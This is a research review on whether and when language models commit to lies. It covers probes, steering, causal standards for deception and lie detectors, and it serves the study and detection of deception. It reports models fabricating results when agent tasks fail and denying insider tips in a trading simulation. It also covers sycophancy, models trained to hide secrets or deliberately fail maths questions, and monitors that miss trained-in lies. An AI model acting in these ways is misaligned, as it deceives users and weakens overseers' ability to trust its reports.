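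The regimes may have little to do with decisions. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted the same kind of model to 997 maths solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The fitted states mostly tracked position in the text and token type, and had almost no relation to phases of reasoning. They conclude that reasoning is continuous, but they examined only layer 16, and phases might be easier to find in other layers.

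Other work supports abrupt change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses change-point detection, which finds breaks in a series, to study a model's uncertainty. It reports a sudden shift from exploring possibilities to converging on an answer. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also models reasoning as a series of lasting states. Both approaches can show breaks where the change is gradual, so a study of lies should also fit a gradual model to the same scores and compare how well each model predicts new runs.

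### Does the preference between answers act as a decision variable?

In decision research, a decision variable is an internal quantity whose sign determines the choice and whose size reflects the strength of the evidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has one. They used the difference between two answers' scores before the model turns those scores into probabilities. When each answer is a single token, this difference is the log-odds δ used earlier to determine when the model commits.

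The models judged the contrast, size or shape of objects in images, and the researchers varied how strongly each image favoured one answer. If the difference is a decision variable, it should pass four tests:

- Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model more likely to choose it.
- The difference moves steadily towards that answer as the evidence for it grows.
- Among equally difficult images, a larger difference means the model is more likely to be right.
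- As the evidence grows stronger, the difference gets larger when the model is right and smaller when it is wrong.

The last prediction follows from treating the decision variable as evidence plus random noise. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

| Strength of evidence | Share of right answers | Mean size of the variable when right | Mean size when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
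| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, an error requires noise large enough to outweigh it, and the noise usually does so only narrowly.

Qwen2.5-7B passed all four tests on all three image tasks. On the contrast task, the difference rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence when the model answered correctly and fell by 1.11 when it answered wrongly. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's difference did not change with the evidence when it got the contrast task wrong. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Qwen which of two cities had more people. It was right only 61.8% of the time, but the difference still showed the predicted pattern.

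The pattern did not hold on harder questions about blurred scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. Answers were still more likely to be right when the difference was larger, but the difference never shrank on errors as the image became clearer. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the researchers couldn't say what the evidence was or whether the theory had failed.

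The difference also predicted later behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues let a model withhold any contrast answer to which it assigned less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of the contrast answers, mostly those with the smallest differences. The researchers call this near-optimal, but 91.2% of the withheld answers were right, so the model's threshold was far too high even though it ranked its answers well.

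The researchers measured the difference at the answer, and a single noisy assessment would produce all four patterns without any accumulation. The experiment could still serve as a first test for lying. Researchers could vary how much a job candidate gains by inventing an offer, and change irrelevant details such as names to add noise. If the choice depends on a decision variable, the log-odds of lying should rise steadily with the gain. The fourth test would be harder to adapt because it needs a known balance point, such as the gain at which the model lies half the time.

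### Does the model's activity change after it commits?

Rats' brain activity depends less on incoming clicks once they have made up their minds. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) looks for a similar change in language models, using this equation:

next state = A × current state + B × outside input + noise

A describes how activity continues by itself, and B describes the effect of outside input. A's largest eigenvalue measures persistence. At 0.90, a disturbance shrinks by 10% at each step, while at 0.93 it shrinks by only 7%, so the activity lasts longer.

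In the recordings by Luo, Kim and colleagues, persistence rose after the estimated moment of commitment in 75 of 115 sessions, with a median increase of 0.016 across all sessions. The analysis reuses their data and commitment estimates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In the language-model experiment, five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters completed factual statements. Persistence across the generated tokens did not rise significantly around the answer in any of 54 tests. But the confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, at least 30 times the increase in rats. The measure is also unreliable when the input depends on the system's own state, as it does when a model reads the words it has just written. The experiment therefore can't show whether persistence rises by as much as it did in rats.

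The same work reports that input explained about half of the change in the models' hidden states, compared with about a tenth or less in the animal recordings. The figure for the models depends on how detailed the description of the input is. In two models, it fell from over half to about a fifth when the researchers described the input with two numbers instead of eight.

The language models could have made a decision even if persistence clearly hadn't risen. In a separate experiment, three kinds of recurrent network, which feed their activity back into themselves, learned a simulated clicks task as well as three kinds without such loops. When the networks had to wait before responding, persistence rose more in all three recurrent kinds. A rat also has to hold its choice until it moves, whereas a language model no longer has to hold its choice once it has written a short answer. The experiment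 on language models didn't test instructed lies or long reasoning.

### Longer reasoning before a lie

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in the number of tokens that models write before answering. They asked three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", who speaks without regard for the truth. These were the typical lengths of the reasoning, with truth-telling set to 1:

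| Model | Truth-teller | Liar | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 1 | 3.13 | 4.05 |

The Gemma figures exclude responses without reasoning, which made up 28.4% of Gemma's answers as a truth-teller and 5.8% as a liar.

Morales and colleagues expected bullshitting to need the fewest tokens, because a bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth, but it needed about as many tokens as lying, or more. The models also differed in how they behaved as bullshitters. gpt-oss chose the right answer 76.1% of the time, while Gemma did so only 11.9% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so Gemma was behaving much like a liar.

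Judging from the reasoning, the extra length may have several causes. In one response, gpt-oss identified D as correct, ruled it out, and picked A from the three false options. In others, the models worked out what their role required, ranked the false answers by how convincing they were, or considered whether the instruction was a safety test. Most of these steps don't accumulate evidence. In a drift-diffusion model, time spent understanding the role would count as nondecision time.

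A bias towards honesty could also make lies slower. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare reasoning texts that ended in honest and deceptive recommendations, and it rated the honest ones more direct 68% of the time. They suggest that deceptive reasoning may lean towards honesty at first and then turn away from it. In a drift-diffusion model with bounds at ±2, σ = 1 and no drift, starting halfway to the honest bound would give mean times of 2.3 for honest answers and 5 for lies. Token counts alone can't distinguish a biased start from weak evidence or extra steps. If questions had only two options, the model wouldn't have to choose between false answers. Forcing it to answer at points during its reasoning would show when it settled on an answer.

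Similarity to human timing doesn't establish a shared process either. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) tracks a model's hidden states across tokens rather than layers. A straight line fitted to three of these states helps predict how much effort people need to process a text, even after accounting for how unexpected each word is. The suggested reason is that models learn from text shaped by human planning. A match with human effort can therefore come from the training text, even if the model and the reader work differently.

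### Where a running total could be

A rat's neurons carry their state forward from one moment to the next, whereas a language model starts each token at layer 1 and uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. No single hidden state therefore has to hold a running total of the evidence.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and compared the resulting runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under greedy decoding, about 90% of pairs produced the same tokens for a while, differing only in their hidden states, until one token differed and the runs quickly diverged. When the researchers limited attention to a window of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before it could change a token.

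When Jaca and colleagues compared two runs one token's hidden state at a time, the distance between the runs fluctuated strongly. It became smoother when they combined neighbouring tokens. They conclude that a single hidden state mainly holds information about its own token and that the model's full state is spread across the context. But they measured distance over the whole hidden state, so a separate test is needed to tell whether a truth direction stays steady while the rest of the vector changes from word to word.

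Changes in a probe's score from one word to the next aren't necessarily noise in a decision. Taking one reading at the end of each sentence would make the readings more comparable. Overlapping windows would also smooth the curve, but neighbouring readings would share tokens, which could create an apparent ramp.

### Which parts of the method can be adapted?

A model does the same amount of layer-by-layer processing for every token. Llama-3.1-8B uses all 32 layers whether a question is easy or hard, so a one-word answer has no response time that varies with difficulty. Layers are also a poor substitute for moments in time, because each has its own weights and does different work. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* describes paths through the layers as an average drift plus a random component. But the layers add no randomness for a given text, so the random component describes how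 paths differ between texts, not noise during a single decision. Response-time methods can be adapted to reasoning of variable length, but not to one-word answers.

The monkeys saw one shape at a time, but a language model usually receives all the evidence in the prompt before it begins its reply. Researchers can instead add statements one by one during the model's reasoning, as Carson and Reisizadeh did with misinformation. They can also imitate the disappearing shapes by blocking later tokens from attending to earlier statements. If those statements still affect the answer, the model must have carried their effect forward through the tokens in between. Blocking attention can disrupt the model in other ways, so a control should block attention to neutral statements of the same length.

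Randomness is harder to match, because a drift-diffusion model adds noise to the running total at every moment, while in a language model noise enters when the software samples a token. Replacing one word with a synonym may change nothing, while another word changes the whole answer. Sampling also can't reveal a choice that the model hasn't made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a model told to choose secretly among ten options had not chosen one, and its later answers were spread across all ten. Researchers can sample many runs or vary irrelevant details of the prompt, but they should use a statistical model that allows large jumps instead of assuming the small, steady noise of ordinary diffusion.

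The model's own words also become evidence for what it writes next, whereas a rat's current preference doesn't change the clicks it hears. Suppose each sentence moves the log-odds that the model would lie, if forced to answer at that point, up or down by 1, and the chance of a move up equals the current probability of a lie. The average rise per sentence is then 0.46 at log-odds of 1 and 0.76 at log-odds of 2. The preference for lying would accelerate without any new outside information, much as if the evidence had become stronger.

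Inserting the same statement at random points can separate its effect from that of the language model's own words. Researchers can measure the statement's immediate effect by keeping the rest of the text fixed. They have to let the language model continue freely to see how the effect grows, and fit a model with feedback, such as the attractor model. Probe scores or forced answers work better for this than resampled deception rates, which don't trend up or down when averaged over all runs.

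Finally, the answer format can determine the response time. This is the easiest mismatch to fix, because researchers can let the model end its reasoning at any point instead of making it fill in a template. Even then, the length of the reasoning isn't a reliable measure of decision time, since DeepSeek-R1 often kept writing long after a probe could predict its answer. Researchers can get a better measure by forcing an answer at different points in the reasoning and counting the tokens before that answer stops changing.

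## Do these signals cause the falsehood or only accompany it?

Suppose a model is reasoning in the role of a job candidate. A probe's score rises steadily, and the model then invents a higher offer. The rise may not show a decision forming. The signal that the probe measures may predict the lie without contributing to it. The score may also track something that often accompanies lying, such as an instruction to deceive or a false claim in the prompt. Or the model may not have made a choice yet, in which case neither probing nor questioning it could reveal one.

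### Looking for a choice that isn't there

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had chatbots play a guessing game in which the model secretly picked one of ten items and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so the question never entered the original game. The reply changed at least once in nearly every game. When GPT-4o had to pick a number, its reply changed on 43% of turns, even at a temperature of 0. The researchers concluded that the models' secret choices drift.

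Yakov Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gives the simpler explanation that the models had no target. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point, every run of a given model has the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so no run can contain a choice that another lacks. Each model could still have settled on the same option in every run, but then its later answers should have agreed, and they were spread across all ten options.

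Shkolnikov then wrote a choice into the prompt: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability, and the drift fell to almost zero. In another version, Shkolnikov added a sampled option to the text, and later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. The models could therefore stick to a choice that was in their context, but the instruction to choose had not created one. Looking up a number in the prompt is easy, so this comparison mainly confirms that asking the question reveals a choice when one exists.

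*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) formalizes the argument. If an agent's replies depend only on the public conversation, it can't stay consistent with a fixed secret that the conversation doesn't determine. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports the same failure in ChatGPT's voice mode, which gave contradictory feedback on guesses and then replied that it had forgotten its number. A model could keep a secret in its reasoning, but only if the system stores that reasoning between turns and the model uses it.

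Asking a model afterwards can't tell researchers when it decided to lie. Shkolnikov's models, for example, gave reasons for choices that resulted from random sampling.

### What counts as a deceptive mechanism?

Shkolnikov proposes a causal standard for research on deception. Before attributing a falsehood to a deceptive mechanism, researchers should rule out four mistakes:

| Mistake | What goes wrong | Test |
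|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | Taking a later report as proof of an earlier choice | Compare with runs in which a choice is known to exist |
| Selection | Taking a sampled answer as the one the model preferred | Read the probabilities before the software picks a token |
| Utility | Assuming the model prefers a falsehood because it misleads someone | Vary what the listener knows and what the lie would gain |
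| Emergence | Assuming the model devised the strategy itself | Compare prompts with and without the strategy |

To test for selection, Shkolnikov asked the models to count entries in an equipment log. The models sometimes gave a false answer that they had rated less likely than the true one. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false.

The utility test used a simulated trading system that had profited from inside information. The preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the system's manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did. The effect depended heavily on wording: it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov also varied whether denial was beneficial, but the models failed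 checks of whether they had understood this.

In the last test, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave a goal and a reason to conceal the tip with one that also explained how to conceal it. The explicit strategy raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The goal alone had much less effect here, though the models might still devise such strategies in other settings.

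A claim about when a model commits to a falsehood has to rule out deferred commitment and selection. Utility concerns why a model deceives, and emergence concerns where its strategy came from, but neither determines whether its statement is a lie.

### Signals that track the expected answer

A probe can be highly accurate in testing and still measure something other than truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play a game. The prompt contained a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer were always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either one.

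With rivals, the true value and the expected answer are opposites. The probe trained on allies ranked the true value accurately in earlier layers but reversed in later ones, and by the last layer its AUROC was 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the true value perfectly from layer 4 to the end, with an AUROC of 1.000 on the same last-layer hidden states. The first probe's reversal therefore doesn't show that the model lost or hid the truth, though it might still show where the model prepares its false answer.

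The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, and it may have been reading a leftover copy of the value from the prompt. In another version, an instructed model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. The probe did no better than chance up to layer 16, then rose to 1.000. So the layer at which a probe can read the truth depends on whether the prompt states the answer.

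### Signals that track someone else's falsehood

A model may also represent a statement as false because a user has just said something wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, such as by accepting that Sydney is Australia's capital. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) identified the attention heads whose output changed most between correct and incorrect user opinions, and those whose output changed most between plain true and false statements. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same for both comparisons. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also among the top heads for instructed lying.

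When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with wrong users 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore help the model resist the falsehood. A probe that detects a "this is wrong" signal in them could give a high score even when the model goes on to correct the user.

The heads can also stay much the same while behaviour changes. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the share of top heads common to both tasks fell only from 79% to 71%.

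Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. This probably explains some cases, but Gemma also misjudged about 31% of plain statements, so it may have agreed with some users because it lacked the correct answer. Separating these cases would require a belief check on each question.

### Disagreement without deceit

A probe sometimes favours the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the musician Sting was a police officer, while a probe favoured "no". Some earlier researchers compared such disagreements to lying.

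Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between model and probe in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by how confident each was. They called a disagreement "deception" only when both were confident and the probe was right. Such cases were rare in two of the three question sets and common in the third, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions.

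Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Combining the probe's probabilities with the model's own gave better results than using the probe alone in four of six tests. If the probe had simply been reading a truth that the model was concealing, adding the model's probabilities should not have helped.

Nobody had told these models to lie, and both are far weaker than current ones, so the study can't show how often disagreements reflect lies today. But calibration remains a possible explanation whenever a probe trained on correct answers outperforms the model.

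### Which parts of a probe affect the answer?

A probe combines many pieces of information, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the components of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They used Long and colleagues' true-or-false task, in which the model has to answer deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, they represented each layer 20 hidden state just before the answer as 16,384 features.

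The researchers ranked these features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's. The other used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would alter the balance between "True" and "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared in both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of features and let the model continue:

new hidden state = old hidden state − sum of (feature's activation × feature's direction)

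| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole truth direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

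Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed its score more than three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. Some features therefore affect the probe's score much more than they affect the model's answers. The probe's direction as a whole still affects the answers, since removing it flipped more of them than removing any set of 16 features.

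Even so, these flips may have little to do with lying. Removing the features may mainly have weakened the model's preference for the word "True". In one test of the features that were high in both rankings, the model answered "True" to 89% of the statements before the removal, and 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False". Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### A preference that comes before the commitment signal

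A signal can also follow an earlier event inside the network. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters two documents that disagreed, for instance, about the year Ireland gained independence. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. At layer 13 of 24, a single direction separated answers taken from the first document from those taken from the second, with an AUROC of 0.994.

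The researchers also compared when different signals appeared on 30 questions. The logit lens showed a preference between the two answers' first tokens at a median layer of 4.5. The commitment signal, which they measured in neurons that feed the layer-13 direction, appeared at a median layer of 11. They conclude that the commitment signal reflects a preference that already exists. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the 4.5 figure needs checking with another method.

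A later signal can still be a cause if the model uses it to pass the preference on. Assefa and Cho steered along the layer-13 direction during the last part of the prompt and around the answer. Without steering, 51.5% of answers came from the second document. Steering one way raised this to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

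The study is about which document a model follows, not whether it lies. Assefa and Cho also swapped the documents' order to check that the direction wasn't just tracking the true answer. But the direction was clearest at the answer's tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so its high AUROC may partly reflect an answer the model had already begun to write.

### What successful interventions establish

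Some internal signals do affect falsehoods. Huan and colleagues made a lying model more honest by steering it, and Rana corrected most wrong answers by moving a late hidden state. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, extended this to Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to. A steering direction taken from instructed lies stopped 97% of its fabrications, and one taken from uninstructed lies stopped 86%.

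Steering in random directions stopped 35% of the fabrications. Without that comparison, the steering effect would have looked more specific than it was. The test also included few fabrications, because the model seldom produced them without steering.

Directions taken from the last prompt token worked best for steering, even though probes for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 there, compared with 0.981 on the response. Luikham applied these directions to every token during generation, so this result doesn't show that deception was already determined by the end of the prompt.

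In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for honest errors. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones. But when they steered the model along the average difference between the two groups, it refused less often and made up more answers. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting, one direction both detected the behaviour and switched it off every time.

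*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a deception direction that could be read but not used for control. Adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from lying runs never restored the truth. Each test had only eight cases. In Jayabahu's game, the direction that gave the more accurate reading of the true value had less effect on an instructed model's answers.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret, because the direction, layer or strength may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had only weak control over δ through steering. A successful intervention can also have several explanations. Akarlar's patches may have made true runs false mainly because false answers were already more likely. In Merrill and Srivastava's patching test, less likely juncture sentences did not necessarily mean less deception. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports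 that steering raised an agent's honesty rate above its 50% baseline, but that stronger steering produced more invalid outcomes. It describes its signals as predictors of behaviour and leaves the mechanism open.

If an intervention at the tenth token turns a lie into an honest answer, the experiment has found a cause of the lie. It has also shown that the lie was still reversible at that token.

### Controls for a claim about timing

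To show that a model commits to a lie at a particular token, researchers need to check what the model believes, compare the run with ones where it had the same incentive to lie but answered honestly, and record its probabilities before sampling. Without those probabilities, they could mistake an unlikely token drawn by chance for one the model preferred.

Researchers should train the probe on both honest and deceptive cases, and vary which word or letter stands for each answer. They should also report the model's lie rate separately for each true answer. Two of Jayabahu's models lied about 50% of the time because they gave rivals the same answer every time, whatever the truth was.

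Researchers who retrain a probe for each condition should also test a single fixed probe across all conditions. Across 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so the large differences came mostly from retraining. A fixed probe can also fail. One that Jayabahu trained on values stated in the prompt fell to an AUROC of 0.282 when a model had to work the value out.

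Researchers should compare each intervention with controls that use random directions of the same size, or hidden states copied from other runs with the same outcome. They should also check that the text remains coherent and measure the final answer, since an intervention may change the probe's score or one sentence's probability without changing the answer.

Finally, the same intervention should change the answer when applied before the proposed commitment point but not when applied after it. Researchers should apply it for the same number of tokens each time and check that it still alters the hidden states at the later position. Otherwise, it might fail there only because it was weaker. The click experiment on rats included a test of this kind, but none of the steering and patching experiments described above included one for a lie.

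## Can a lie be detected before it is written?

Suppose a company wants to stop an AI agent from telling users that it has finished a task when it has failed. A detector could predict the lie from the prompt, catch it while the model is writing, or judge the statement once it is complete. Predicting from the prompt leaves the most time to act, but it can only identify situations in which the model tends to lie. Judging the complete statement uses the most evidence, but by then the company can only hold the message back. Detection during generation could use evidence from the particular run and still leave time to change what the model writes.

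A detector that classifies finished text well may still give no early warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, showed this using loops in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit, a failure that is easier to time than a lie. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the limit had an almost perfect AUROC but could not fire before the end. In one model, three probes had nearly the same AUROC, but one flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as either of the others. Ranking 27 probes by AUROC did little to predict which would give the most warning.

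### Signs of deception several steps ahead

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* looks for early signs of deception in Qwen3-14B working as an agent, using tools over several steps. Its tasks could not be completed as asked, for instance because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could admit this or make up a result, and nobody told it to deceive. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 others. Half the runs in each set were deceptive.

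They identified the decisive step in each run, the first one that revealed the outcome, such as creating a fake file or reporting the failure. The detector used only hidden states from earlier steps. It averaged them within each step and then across steps, and compared the result with stored examples:

deception score = distance from honest runs − distance from deceptive runs

To see how early the signal appeared, the researchers removed the latest steps one at a time and trained a new detector for each window:

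| Latest steps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The detector was as accurate with seven steps removed as with none. But the earliest window can include only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, because shorter runs have no steps left, and longer runs may be easier to classify. The researchers also tested each of the eight detectors on all eight windows. All of them did best on the earliest window, even those trained on later ones, which suggests that the runs in it were easier.

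In a second analysis, the researchers applied the same detectors, without retraining, to the first step of each run, then to the first two, and so on. The mean AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten, although most detectors fell back close to chance at eleven. The researchers conclude that the signal builds up as the agent works. However, the detectors had been trained on averages over several steps, so they may have missed a signal already present in the first. The set of runs also shrinks as the number of steps grows. Training a new detector on the first step alone would help separate these explanations.

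The detector may also be detecting tasks that tend to lead to deception, rather than a decision to deceive. The agent ran at temperature 0, so if its tools always respond the same way, each task has only one outcome, and every comparison between honest and deceptive runs is between different tasks. The researchers penalised the detector for relying on differences between their five types of task, but tasks of the same type also differ, and some may make it easier to invent a result. They don't report how well the task description or the agent's visible steps would predict the outcome without hidden states. A better test would run each task many times with random sampling and compare only honest and deceptive runs of the same task.

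In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover made this kind of comparison in conversations. Three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B played roles such as a sales assistant whose product has a defect. The 48 scenarios included no instruction to lie, but the models often lied. Glover compared each deceptive answer only with honest answers from the same scenario. A probe on the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the model. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.59, about the same as guessing.

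This comparison largely guarantees the poor result at the end of the prompt, because runs with the same text have the same hidden states there. The much better result on the answer comes from averaging over the answer's tokens, so it shows that the probe can recognise deception while it is being written or afterwards, but not how early it can do so.

### Lie detectors on finished statements

Many current lie detectors build on linear probes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. Its researchers paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a probe on hidden states from partway through the statements. To judge a response, they averaged the probe's scores across the tokens in that response. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

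Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector classifies each response by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold set on whole responses, detection in role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues also tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The first was the Apollo probe, and the second was a probe that read the model's hidden state as it answered "did you lie?" The third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the conversation and the written reasoning. When prompts led the models to lie about trivia, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

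The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing maths questions. The models mentioned the secret in their reasoning but denied it in their answers. Three of the detectors did much worse on these lies. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

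| Detector | Lies caused by a prompt | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge still scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret.

Training doesn't explain all of these failures. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did little better than guessing when an ordinary model was prompted to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training probably weakened it. On the trained-in lies, the Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set in advance no longer separated them. A live monitor would have the same problem, because its threshold must be set before anyone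 knows what kind of lie to expect.

Detectors that only read text can do surprisingly well. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 without access to the models' internals and 0.945 with it, and a rival team slightly beat both scores on the last day. EleutherAI's text-only method used a judge model with 9 billion parameters, which answered the question itself, listed the claims in the tested model's reply and assessed them. The version with internal access used the same judge and also asked the tested model to assess its own reply. It used a linear probe only for conversations with tool use in which the judge had found no claims to check. When EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider range of lies, each one gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive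 ones on at least one dataset.

A text judge can also do better than guessing when the reply contains no evidence of a lie. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma claimed not to know the answer. That claim would be a lie only for the first group. Three judges distinguished the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question gave a higher AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, so they were predicting from the question even though they appeared to be assessing the finished reply.

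### True statements that mislead

A truth probe may miss deception when every statement is true. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When told to mislead without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times.

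Berger then trained truth probes on other statements, either by themselves or as answers to questions, and tested them on the same 97 sets of answers:

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Questions and answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
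| Mistral | Questions and answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Questions and answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Training on questions and answers helped the probes detect misleading truths, perhaps because many of these don't answer the question. If so, the probes might also flag harmless off-topic replies, but Berger did not test this. The models also didn't write the misleading answers, and a model that chose to mislead might produce different signals.

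Glover's probe has a different weakness because it was trained on deception that the models chose themselves. It detects hidden defects well but can miss plain falsehoods that conceal little, because its direction was almost identical to one based only on concealment (cosine similarity of 0.98 to 1.00). Combining the probe with a text-based detector raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.99.

### Signals while the model is writing

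Token probabilities are available throughout generation, so they would be a convenient way to detect a lie if they changed reliably when a model lied. *Confidently Deceptive* reports no common pattern across three models. When the models were instructed to give false answers to moral dilemmas, the average probability of the tokens they wrote rose by 0.017 to 0.038 in Qwen3-32B, but fell by 0.047 to 0.068 in gpt-oss-20b and by 0.016 to 0.029 in GLM-4.7-Flash. These averages cover the whole response, including the reasoning, so they could miss a brief change just before a false word.

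Asking the models how likely their answers were to be true worked better than using token probabilities. In tests that didn't instruct them to lie, it detected deceptive responses from Qwen and GLM with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.52 to 0.74. But this only works once the model has an answer.

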